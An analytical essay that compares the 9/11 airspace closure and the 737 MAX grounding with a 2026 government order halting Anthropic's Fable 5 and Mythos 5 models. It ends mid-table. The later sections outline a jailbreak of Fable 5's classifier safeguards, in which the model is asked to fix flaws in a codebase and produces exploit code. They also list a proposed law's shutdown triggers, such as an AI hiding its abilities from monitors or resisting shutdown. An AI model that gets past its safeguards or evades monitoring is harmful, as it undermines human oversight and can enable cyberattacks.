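Reagan National was the last large airport to reopen, because it is so close to the White House and the Pentagon that searching its terminals could not remove the danger. From September 15, aircraft stranded there could leave during set hours, without passengers and heading south, but none could land. Ho (2001), in *Reagan National Airport reopens with elaborate security precautions*, reported that when the airport reopened on October 4, six airlines flew from there to eight airports, on routes that avoided monuments and government offices. The FAA's spokesman later told the Canadian researchers that it had reopened in late October, but he may have been thinking of October 26, the date set for flights to 18 more cities. Private pilots never regained all the access they had before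 the attacks, according to *GA Remembers 9/11*, an account by their association, AOPA.

### What did the closure cost the airlines?

The closure cost US passenger airlines about $1 billion. They lost several times as much over the following months because people were afraid to fly.

The industry's trade association put the closure's cost to major carriers higher, at $1.36 billion, according to Warwick, by multiplying their daily operating costs of $340 million by four. The Joint Economic Committee Democratic Staff objected in *Assessing Losses for the Airline Industry and Its Workers* (2001) that a parked aircraft burns no fuel and that some employees go unpaid when flights are canceled. Analysts had already expected the airlines to lose money that September. With those corrections, the staff put the cost at $815 million to $1 billion.

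The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reached a similar figure by another method. Its *Financial Management* (2001) estimated that passenger airlines lost $1.16 billion in revenue over the four days and saved $175 million on fuel.

| Estimated loss, in billions of dollars | GAO, passenger airlines only | Industry, including cargo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 11–14 | 0.99 | 1.32 |
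| September 15–30 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| October–December | 3.76 to 7.75 | 5.90 |
| Total | 6.48 to 10.47 | 10.13 |

By GAO's figures, the first four days account for 9 to 15 percent of the losses through the end of the year. This share probably overstates the effect of the closure, because GAO assumed that airlines earned nothing for four days. In fact they resumed flying on the third, and many passengers would have stayed home on September 13 and 14 anyway. But the estimate covers only passenger airlines and leaves out other losses. Reno, for instance, lost about $40 million in revenue related to its air races when the ban on flying by sight forced their cancellation.

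GAO made its forecast within three weeks of the attacks, but later data also point to demand as the larger problem. In *Assessing the Impact of the September 11 Terrorist Attacks*, Ito and Lee (2003) found a temporary fall in demand of more than 30 percent and a lasting fall of about 7.4 percent that the economy and the season could not explain and that had not faded by November 2003. Passenger numbers did not return to their August 2001 level until March 2004, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Twenty Years Later, How Does Post-9/11 Air Travel Compare* (2021). A few days without revenue can't explain a permanent cut in flights, although Continental blamed the airspace closure when it announced on September 15 that it would cut its long-term schedule by 20 percent and lay off as many as 12,000 people.

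GAO had advised Congress to distinguish the effects of the government's closure from those of the economic downturn, according to its *State of the U.S. Commercial Airline Industry and Possible Issues* (2001). Congress instead created a single $5 billion fund for losses from the ground stop and any other losses the attacks caused before the end of the year. The law, which President George W. Bush signed on September 22, also offered $10 billion in loan guarantees.

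The fund was about five times the cost of the closure, but the airlines claimed more than it held. According to GAO's *Aviation Assistance* (2003), the 14 major carriers claimed $5.6 billion and received $4.1 billion of the $4.6 billion the government paid out. Each airline received a share based on its size, up to the amount of its actual losses, so only eight of the 14 recovered all their losses. Insurers also raised the major carriers' annual premiums for war and terrorism insurance from about $12 million to more than $700 million. The FAA reimbursed airlines for 30 days of the increase and began selling them this insurance itself.

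### What did Boeing have to prove?

Boeing was already working on a software change when the FAA grounded the MAX. According to The Business Standard's *Events in Boeing's 737 MAX crisis*, Boeing had thought in November 2018 that the change might take six to eight weeks, and US officials expected in April 2019 that the grounding would last at least two months. Boeing hoped for approval in December 2019 until the FAA told it that the aircraft would not fly before 2020.

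The repair took so long partly because its scope grew. Boeing began by changing MCAS, the software that had pushed the nose down in both crashes. The FAA and outside reviewers eventually identified seven safety issues. Six concerned the design, and only three of those concerned MCAS alone, according to *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, a document published by a Senate committee. Boeing rewrote the software to use two flight control computers at once. In March 2020 it also agreed to separate wiring bundles that regulators considered dangerous.

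The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) describes what came next. Engineers tested how the new software behaved when parts of the system failed, and did not finish until August 2020. Airline crews flew simulated emergencies so that the FAA could measure their workload. The agency audited how Boeing had written the software, then flew the modified aircraft with the company for a week. A board of experts who had not worked on the original certification, including some from NASA and the Air Force, reviewed the changes separately. FAA Administrator Stephen Dickson took the new pilot training and flew the aircraft for two hours.

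Dickson lifted the ban on November 18, 2020, but airlines had to install the new software and train their pilots in simulators before they could fly the MAX again. FAA inspectors also had to examine each newly built MAX. American Airlines carried the first US passengers on December 29.

Other regulators did their own reviews. They had disagreed with the FAA in 2019 about when to ground the aircraft, and many no longer relied on the FAA's judgment that it was safe. EASA, the European regulator, let the MAX return on January 27, 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. China, the first country to ground the MAX, was among the last to let it fly again. Its regulator accepted the modified design in December 2021, but no Chinese airline carried passengers on a MAX until January 2023. The pandemic and poor relations with the United States may have contributed to that delay.

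### What did the grounding cost?

The grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded*. By April 2019 Boeing had counted only $1 billion in costs. It kept building aircraft it could not deliver, then halted production from January to May 2020. When the grounding ended, 450 finished jets were still undelivered, according to Business Traveler USA's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020).

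Southwest estimated that the grounding reduced its 2019 operating income by $828 million, and American estimated its own loss from the grounding that year at about $540 million before tax. These sums can't simply be added to Boeing's, because Boeing's total includes compensation to airlines. After March 2020 the airlines had little need for the grounded aircraft, because the pandemic had sharply reduced the number of people flying.

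Boeing's loss averaged about $32 million a day over the 616 days of the ban. The 2001 closure cost passenger airlines about $250 million a day, nearly eight times as much, even before adjusting for inflation. The grounding cost more in total only because it lasted so much longer.

### Why was the grounding so much harder to end?

A grounding for a design fault can generally end only when someone has proved a repair, whereas a closure can end once an outside threat has passed or, as in September 2001, before anyone can show that it has. Mineta reopened the airspace two days after the attacks without knowing whether other hijackers were still at large. Officials could, however, establish whether staff had searched a given airport and tightened its screening. Hundreds of airports could complete these steps at the same time, and a failure at one did not hold up the rest.

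Every MAX had the same fault, so every airline had to wait for the same repair, however careful it was. Groundings are much shorter when mechanics can check aircraft one at a time, as with the 737 MAX 9, which returned to service after 20 days in 2024. They are shorter still when a trusted fix already exists, as it did for the Airbus A320s in November 2025.

The FAA's grounding of the MAX on March 13, 2019 also reversed the burden of proof. Officials had wanted evidence that the aircraft was dangerous before they would ground it, but now they wanted evidence that it was safe before they would let it fly again. Ambiguous evidence, which would have left the MAX flying before the grounding, would now have kept it on the ground.

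### Does the cost of restarting make officials slower to stop?

An official could reasonably demand more evidence before giving an order that may take 20 months to undo. Other halts fit this idea. The FAA can lift a ground stop within hours, and it usually orders one faster than it grounds a fleet. But failing controllers' radios are also easier to notice than a possible hidden design fault, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the FAA orders ground stops faster because they are easier to undo or because the danger is clearer.

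The MAX is poor evidence for the idea, because in March 2019 officials did not expect a long grounding. If anything, their optimism discouraged a grounding, because a repair that seemed only months away made one look unnecessary as well as cheap. The inspector general also attributed the delay to the wait for detailed data, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*.

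September 11 doesn't support this either. A day after the shutdown, the FAA still had no timetable for reopening the airspace, so Ben Sliney, the Command Center manager who gave the order to land, is very unlikely to have weighed the cost of a restart.

The FAA's actions after 2020 are a better test, because by then everyone in the industry knew how long a grounding could last and how much it could cost. If that knowledge made officials hesitate, later groundings should have been slower. The MAX 9 and MD-11 groundings were no slower than comparable earlier ones, but in both cases the damage was obvious. Fear of a long and expensive restart could influence officials most when they only suspect a hidden fault, and the FAA has not had to ground a fleet on such a suspicion since 2019.

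## Which features let aviation stop so quickly?

Eight features allow aviation to stop within hours, and probably the most important is that every flight soon ends by itself. On September 11, 2001, a ground stop alone, which prevents takeoffs, would have cut the number of planes in the air by about half in an hour. But these features mostly shorten the time it takes to comply with an order to stop, not the time it takes to issue one. Nearly all of them were present in March 2019, and the FAA still took 85 hours to ground the 737 MAX.

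### What the FAA could rely on

A single agency, the FAA, controls air traffic throughout the United States. On September 11 its Command Center could send one order to all 22 regional centers, and no state, airport or airline had to agree to it. The FAA built this central control to manage congestion, not emergencies. According to an FAA history, demand first outgrew airports and airspace in the Northeast, and in the 1970s a central office began to control departure times and routes.

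The defense of US airspace that morning had no such single authority. An Air Force history published by the Department of Defense concludes that it depended perhaps most on coordination within and between the FAA and NORAD. That coordination largely failed. The National Security Archive's *FAA Believed Second 9/11 Plane Heading Towards NY for Emergency Landing* (2005), an introduction to FAA records of the attacks, describes the agency's response as "woefully unprepared and disorderly". Yet the same agency landed about 4,500 aircraft without incident. The order to land went from the Command Center to the regional centers and on to the crews, and nobody along the way had to wait for another organization. To send fighters, however, officers had to get an approval, a target and a position from other people.

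The FAA also knew where nearly every aircraft was, so controllers could see which ones had not yet landed. *Why the FAA Ordered the Biggest US Ground Stop Since 9/11* (Sunny K S, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the agency said it had accounted for every flight in the air, even with unreliable radar. People outside the government can now follow a halt too. Ground Stop Watch's *FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026) mapped traffic on the day of that stop, using volunteers' receivers to pick up the positions aircraft broadcast.

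Controllers could speak to each airline crew directly and did not have to persuade anyone. On September 11 they gave incredulous pilots little explanation. They asked crews to make sure their cockpits were secure and to say where they intended to land, according to CNN (2002).

Relatively few organizations had to obey, and they had strong reasons to. A small number of companies do most of the flying, and in 2019 Southwest, American and United had 72 of the 74 MAX aircraft registered in the United States. An airline needs an operating certificate and a pilot needs a license, and the FAA can take away both. On September 11 the airlines had little need of that threat because their own passengers and crews were in danger, and American stopped its departures nationwide before the FAA did. The order had no effect on the hijackers, who did not depend on a license and did not intend to land.

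Safety engineers call a condition in which a machine can do no harm a "safe state". A train can reach one by braking, but an aircraft has to reach a runway, so an order to land works only if there are enough suitable airports within range. On September 11, the FAA told pilots to land at the nearest airport "as soon as practical", in Dwyre's words, which left crews some choice. Flights from Europe had fewer options. *Closure of the North American Airspace, September 11, 2001* reports that the first of them were already entering North American airspace without enough fuel to go back, and that about 235 international flights landed in Canada.

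In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow called a process tightly coupled if it has little slack and cannot wait. An aircraft in flight has to keep moving until it lands, but one at the gate can wait for hours, so a ground stop is much easier to carry out than an order to land.

Operations staff were free to act before headquarters had decided. Boston and New York Centers stopped traffic in their own areas, and the Command Center ordered the national ground stop while executives were still discussing it. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini's *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), a study of organizations that do hazardous work, including air traffic control, found that at busy times authority shifts from senior people to those with the most relevant skill, and that these organizations also rehearse separate routines for emergencies. In 2001 the Command Center's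 staff had no rehearsed routine for clearing the airspace, so they extended the methods they used on busy days.

Military officers also sometimes acted before getting approval. According to the 9/11 Commission, the commander of NORAD's Northeast sector asked Major General Larry Arnold for permission to launch fighters, and Arnold recalled telling him to "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later". The launch order came about eight minutes after Boston Center's call. The FAA's staff, however, did not feel free to make every decision themselves. The Command Center ordered every civil aircraft in the country to land but left the decision to request fighters to FAA headquarters.

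Once the airliners had landed, violations were also easy to see, and the authorities could punish them. AIN reported that by midday on September 14, NORAD had at least 100 fighters ready to take off within 15 minutes. Enforcement probably mattered least in the first few hours, when very few fighters were in the air and almost every crew obeyed without it.

Finally, flights end on their own, because an aircraft carries limited fuel and its crew already plans to land. Officials can therefore clear the airspace just by stopping departures and waiting.

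### How far would a ground stop alone have cleared the sky?

When takeoffs and landings are roughly in balance, the number of aircraft in the air equals the number of departures per hour multiplied by the average flight time in hours. This is an example of Little's law, a result in the mathematics of queues that John Little proved in 1961.

AIN put the number of flights on a typical weekday in 2001 at 40,000. Suppose that nine-tenths of them left during the 16 busiest hours, or 2,250 an hour, and that the average flight lasted two hours. Then 2,250 × 2 = 4,500 aircraft would have been in the air at once, very close to the FAA's count of 4,546. The two-hour assumption is reasonable, since the same calculation with the FAA's recent figures, 44,360 flights a day and about 5,500 aircraft in the air at peak times, gives an average of 2.2 hours.

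The speed at which the sky clears also depends on the mix of short and long flights. Suppose that half of all flights last one hour, 30 percent last two hours, 15 percent last four and 5 percent last six. The average is still two hours. An aircraft on a two-hour flight is in the air one hour after a ground stop only if it took off during the last hour before the stop. The numbers still flying after one hour are therefore:

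- one-hour flights: none
- two-hour flights: 0.30 × 2,250 × 1 = 675
- four-hour flights: 0.15 × 2,250 × 3 = about 1,012
- six-hour flights: 0.05 × 2,250 × 5 = about 563

These add up to 2,250, half of the original 4,500. The short flights disappear quickly, and the long ones take most of the afternoon.

The next table applies the same shares to the 4,546 aircraft in the air at 9:42 a.m. on September 11. The last column uses the landing figures Norman Mineta gave the 9/11 Commission and assumes that the first 700 landings took until 9:50.

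| Eastern time | In the air with a ground stop alone (estimate) | In the air after the order to land |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9:42 a.m. | 4,546 | 4,546 |
| 9:50 a.m. | 4,240 | 3,850 |
| 10:40 a.m. | 2,350 | 1,050 |
| 12:16 p.m. | 880 | 0 |
| 1:42 p.m. | 230 | 0 |
| 3:42 p.m. | 0 | 0 |

By 10:40, about 3,500 aircraft had landed, but roughly 2,200 of them would have landed by then without the order to land. A ground stop alone would have taken until about 11:54 to reduce the number in the air to 1,050. The order therefore gave air defenders a mostly empty sky about 75 minutes sooner and put the last aircraft on the ground almost three and a half hours sooner.

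These figures are rough. With the same mix of short and long flights, a ground stop alone would have left about 1,950 aircraft in the air at 10:40 if the average flight lasted an hour and a half, and about 2,800 if it lasted two and a half hours. Takeoffs probably also outnumbered landings, because at 9:42 in New York it was 6:42 in Los Angeles and traffic was still building. An unusually large share of the aircraft had therefore only recently taken off, so the sky would have cleared more slowly than estimated and the order to land would have made more difference.

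The estimate also uses 9:42 as the start of the ground stop, which actually began at 9:25. Using the earlier time changes the share still flying by about six percentage points at most. The estimate excludes flights from overseas, on the assumption that they would have turned back or landed in Canada in either case.

The ground stop of November 13, 2026 offers a partial check on the estimate, because the FAA did not order aircraft to land. About 3,500 were in the air when it began at 3:54 p.m., according to Sunny K S. When Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy briefed reporters, his latest count was fewer than 400. ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026) carried its first report from officials at that briefing at 8:35 p.m. With the mix of flights assumed for 2001, the number would have fallen below 400 at about 7:15 p.m., so Duffy's count fits the estimate.

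It is not a strict test, however, because medical flights could continue, some aircraft were still arriving from overseas, and many crews cut their flights short without a general order to land. By 7:05 p.m. the data company Cirium had counted 827 diversions, including 670 returns to the departure airport. That is equal to almost a quarter of the aircraft in the air at the start, so the sky would have cleared more slowly if everyone had flown on as planned.

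### Why didn't these features ground the 737 MAX sooner?

In March 2019, the FAA had the same radar, radios and legal powers over airlines as on September 11, 2001, and it needed to stop far fewer aircraft.

| Feature | September 11, 2001 | 737 MAX, March 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One authority over the whole system | Yes, within the United States | Yes for US airlines and airspace, but not for flights elsewhere |
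| Live location for nearly every aircraft | Yes | Yes |
| Live channel to each crew | Yes, except for some private pilots | Yes |
| Few licensed operators with reason to obey | Yes for airlines | Yes |
| Safe stopped state within reach | Yes, partly thanks to Canada | Yes, at the planned destination |
| Operations staff free to act before headquarters decides | Yes | No |
| Violations visible and punishable | Yes, for most aircraft | Yes |
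| Flights end by themselves | Yes | Yes |

These features worked as well in 2019 as in 2001. Once the FAA grounded the MAX, those already in the air finished their flights and then stayed on the ground. If the last one landed six hours after the order, the wait for the order accounted for 93 percent of the total delay. On September 11, that wait accounted for 20 percent of the delay, counting from the second tower strike. Better radios or more runways could have shortened the halt in 2001, but in 2019 they would have saved a few hours out of almost four days.

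The physical features therefore mainly determine how quickly the industry can comply with an order to stop. They can also affect how quickly officials issue the order, because they provide evidence. Refined satellite data on the Ethiopian aircraft's flight path helped persuade the FAA to ground the MAX. But such data is of limited use until officials agree on what it means.

How quickly a halt is ordered depends first on how clear the danger is. Leaders have to work out what is happening, which Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and colleagues call sense-making in *The Politics of Crisis Management* (2005). On September 11 this was difficult even for controllers who could see an aircraft on their screens. According to the National Security Archive, controllers in New York saw United 175 heading "right towards the city" ten minutes after the first tower strike, and thought it was trying to make an emergency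 landing.

Mike McCormick, who headed New York Center, remembered this differently. In ABC News' *Watching Sept. 11 on a Flight Screen* (2002), he said that for 11 minutes "we knew what was going to happen". Perhaps some people in the building understood sooner than others. But the FAA compiled most of its records within weeks of the attacks, and McCormick spoke 11 months later, so the records are probably the better guide to what most controllers believed. In any case, New York Center closed its airspace only after the second strike. Its staff had the radar, radios and authority they needed several minutes earlier, but they weren't yet certain what they were seeing.

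Aviation also stops faster when operations staff can act before persuading their managers, the one feature missing in 2019. FAA engineers in Seattle recommended grounding the MAX, but they could not order it, and their managers disagreed. If any one of these engineers had been able to stop the fleet, as a regional center can stop its own departures, the FAA might well have grounded the MAX a day or more sooner.

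No agency is likely to let individual engineers ground a fleet, because a grounding costs so much. The FAA already requires higher-level approval for more disruptive orders. A single facility can order a short local stop, but the agency's acting head had to sign the 2019 grounding order. Cost can therefore slow an order even if nobody thinks about money during the emergency, because existing rules require more people to approve an expensive halt.

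There is less evidence that officials themselves hesitate because of the disruption a halt would cause. On September 11 the Command Center ordered the ground stop 17 minutes before the much more disruptive order to land. The delay could reflect the greater disruption, but the Pentagon crash in between had also made the danger clearer. The 2026 ground stop fits all three influences, since the danger was plain, traffic managers could act alone and the order was easy to reverse. It came 18 minutes after the first instability, which Duffy put at 3:36 p.m.

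### Are an attack and a design fault too different to compare?

Someone might object that the two cases have little in common. On September 11 people were deliberately crashing aircraft, and another attack might have been minutes away. In March 2019 officials suspected a fault that might not cause another crash for weeks. On this view, the slower response in 2019 was reasonable and is not evidence of how aviation works.

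This is a good reason not to expect a grounding within 39 minutes. But the distinction between time to order and time to comply still holds, because the FAA had almost the same means of stopping aircraft in both years. Those means therefore cannot explain why one order took so much longer than the other. The objection points to differences in how obvious and how urgent the danger was, and these help determine the time to order.

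Comparing more similar events leads to the same conclusion. During the September 11 attacks, the FAA moved much faster after the second tower strike than before it, with the same staff and equipment. It also acted much faster on the 737 MAX 9 in 2024, when everyone could see the hole in the aircraft, than it did on the MAX in 2019.

On September 11 the danger was clearer than in the 2019 grounding of the 737 MAX, fewer people had to agree, and waiting was more dangerous. Because all three factors differed, the two cases cannot show which one caused most of the delay in 2019. Comparisons within each kind of emergency suggest that clarity mattered most, but there are only a handful of them.

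### What happened where a feature was missing?

Private pilots at small airports were outside much of this system in 2001. AIN counted 460 airports with towers and more than 15,000 without, a figure that must include private airstrips. Officials admitted on the afternoon of September 11 that it would be hard to stop private pilots from taking off at airports without towers.

Officials also had trouble telling private pilots about the ban. Advisories for private aviation came early in the afternoon, hours after controllers had spoken to the airline crews. The National Business Aviation Association, which represents companies that fly their own aircraft, sent updates by email, but heavy internet traffic delayed some of them by up to four hours. The FAA's website was so overloaded that hardly anyone could open it. When it came back on September 13, it still listed the 30 major airports as having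 delays of 15 minutes or less, because nobody had updated it.

A private flight also has to land eventually, but the FAA could not physically prevent the next one. Most private pilots probably complied, but the agency had no way to confirm this. It could count the airliners still in the air, but an unauthorized private flight could go unnoticed.

No single authority could close Europe's airspace when volcanic ash arrived in 2010, yet most of northern Europe's airspace closed within about two days of the eruption. The countries did not have to agree on how much risk to accept, because they already shared a forecast and a rule against flying through any ash.

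Authority over the 737 MAX was also split between national regulators, but they had no shared rule for how many crashes justified a grounding. The bans took about four days to spread, even though every regulator knew about the same two crashes. A rule agreed in advance can therefore partly make up for the lack of a single authority. The ash case probably makes this look easier than it is, because countries could use a forecast to see when the danger would reach them, while regulators had no way to predict which MAX would fail next.

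## Can a government order an AI model switched off?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, to take its two newest models offline. Customers everywhere lost access within five hours of the written order. The order, issued under export-control law, only barred foreigners from using the models, but Anthropic disabled them for everyone because it could not tell which of its users were foreign. Members of Congress have since proposed a dedicated shutdown power, but as written it probably would not have applied in June.

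### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both are hosted models, meaning that customers use them over the internet while the developer or a cloud company controls the computers they run on. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which the company considered better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block requests that look dangerous.

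Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11, during a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

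On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model. US export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

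| Date and Eastern time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury secretary about the jailbreak |
| June 12, 1:00 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by the account of a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's directive arrives |
| June 12, about 10:00 p.m. | Both models are offline |
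| June 26 | The government lets Mythos 5 return to some US organizations |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

The 90-minute deadline came in a telephone call, not in the directive. It would have expired at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter arrived and seven and a half hours before the models went offline. The account of the deadline comes from a source on Anthropic's side, and the company did not mention one in its public statement. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The source on Anthropic's side told Herrera and Nolan that the company had received no earlier warning.

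The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company first answered that it would do nothing because the problem was not real. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. Both could be partly right if Anthropic offered to discuss the jailbreak but would not withdraw the models. Either way, the models stayed up until Lutnick ordered them withdrawn, although officials had already asked.

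### How fast was the halt?

Axios reports that Amazon gave its warning on the night of June 11, so the order came roughly 17 to 23 hours later. The FAA took about as long to ground the 737 MAX 9 after the 2024 accident, and 85 hours to ground the MAX after the 2019 crash.

But officials had been worried for longer than that. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations that could use an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't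 based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). If so, the time the government took to issue the order should be counted from before Amazon's warning, though no published account gives a starting date.

Anthropic took at most 4 hours and 39 minutes to comply, compared with the 154 minutes controllers took to clear the sky on September 11. Planes have to land somewhere, but the operator of a hosted model can just stop answering requests, so most of Anthropic's delay was probably not technical. On the day the company complied, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his colleagues were still arguing their case to officials. They also had to decide how to keep foreigners out of the service when they had no way to identify them.

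Even so, waiting for the order took up about four-fifths of the total delay, counting from Amazon's warning. The share was 20 percent on September 11 and 93 percent for the 737 MAX.

The halt most resembled the 737 MAX grounding. It stopped one underlying model while Anthropic's others, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running, just as older 737s kept flying in 2019. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described the halt as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most capable available).

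The order had a wider effect than the FAA's grounding of the MAX, which did not bind foreign airlines abroad. Because Anthropic controlled access to Fable 5 in every country, one letter from the US government was enough to have it removed worldwide.

### What had the government seen?

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters reporter who saw the letter (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Anthropic complained that he gave no specifics, and understood from conversations that the real concern was the jailbreak. The two explanations are compatible, because only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities, and a foreign service that got past them could use those abilities without Anthropic's approval.

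Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was trivial. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit.

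Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. The researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

These tests suggest that Amazon's demonstration was harmless, but they do not show that the safeguards were sound. A safeguard that fails on an easy task might also fail on a harder task that only Mythos can do. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the standard Mythos had set. On that view, it hardly matters that weaker models could do what Fable did in the demonstration.

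Anthropic answered that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak had unlocked only requests within that margin. Outside testers, government agencies and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. By Anthropic's account, government researchers who later tested the original and improved safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

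So the public evidence of danger was thin, much thinner than what the FAA had in March 2019 after two similar crashes. The case for acting anyway is that a brief halt is easier to reverse than a disaster, as the FAA's critics argued then. Commerce officials may also have had intelligence they could not publish. But a threshold this low is hard to apply consistently. Anthropic pointed out that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly every new model from any leading company. A comparable rule in aviation would ground any aircraft type with a known minor defect.

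Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this action did not meet that standard.

### How did the models return?

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks reached an impasse by the following Tuesday. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on June 26, two weeks after the order. Controls on both models ended on the evening of June 30, after 18 days, about as long as the 737 MAX 9 was grounded in 2024. Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

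As with the MAX, the company had to satisfy the government before the halt could end. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also interrupts more harmless programming work. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Lutnick required Anthropic to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards.

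The repair was much quicker than Boeing's partly because Anthropic could install it for every user at once.

None of the changes Anthropic published dealt with nationality, and the company reopened Fable 5 to users around the world. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, it was unclear how the company had addressed access by foreign nationals. This suggests that officials mainly wanted the safeguards fixed, and that nationality mattered because they could use export law to require the fix.

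### Did export law allow it?

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power. Officials call this kind of private notice to one company an "is-informed" letter. The department has sent them fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to China, according to Just Security. The department can send these letters quickly because the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export license applications, do not have to approve them. Kessler testified that the June letter had no interagency review and did not need one.

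The main legal doubt is whether anyone exported anything. A customer of a hosted model sends it text and receives text back, while the model stays on the company's servers. Export-control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover this kind of remote access. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The letter might also conflict with the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

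An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also objected that Lutnick restricted every foreign national, although one of the rules he cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Rozenshtein (2026) was less skeptical in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, where he thought the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear.

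Anthropic complied without waiting for a court, so the skeptics' point about remote access, though serious, did not slow the halt. Lutnick had threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties, and the company was preparing to go public. A company with less to lose might have kept its model running while lawyers argued. The September 11 order to land would also have worked much less well if airlines had disputed the FAA's authority.

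Export law would also be a poor tool for most AI emergencies, even if it does apply to hosted models. The June order became a shutdown only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to work out which of their users were foreign nationals and what those users could access. If AI companies learn to do this reliably, a similar order would leave the model running for Americans. Such an order also would not stop a company's American staff from running a dangerous model internally.

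### What would the AI Kill Switch Act change?

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January. If it isn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, but by then Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that his party controls.

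The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others through a hosted service or programming interface and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Within 90 days of passage, the Department of Homeland Security would have to make rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down.

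The homeland security secretary could then order any of these steps, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
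- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The table compares this power with the June directive and the FAA's 2019 grounding order.

| | 737 MAX order, 2019 | Commerce directive, 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act, if passed |
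| --- | --- | --- | --- |
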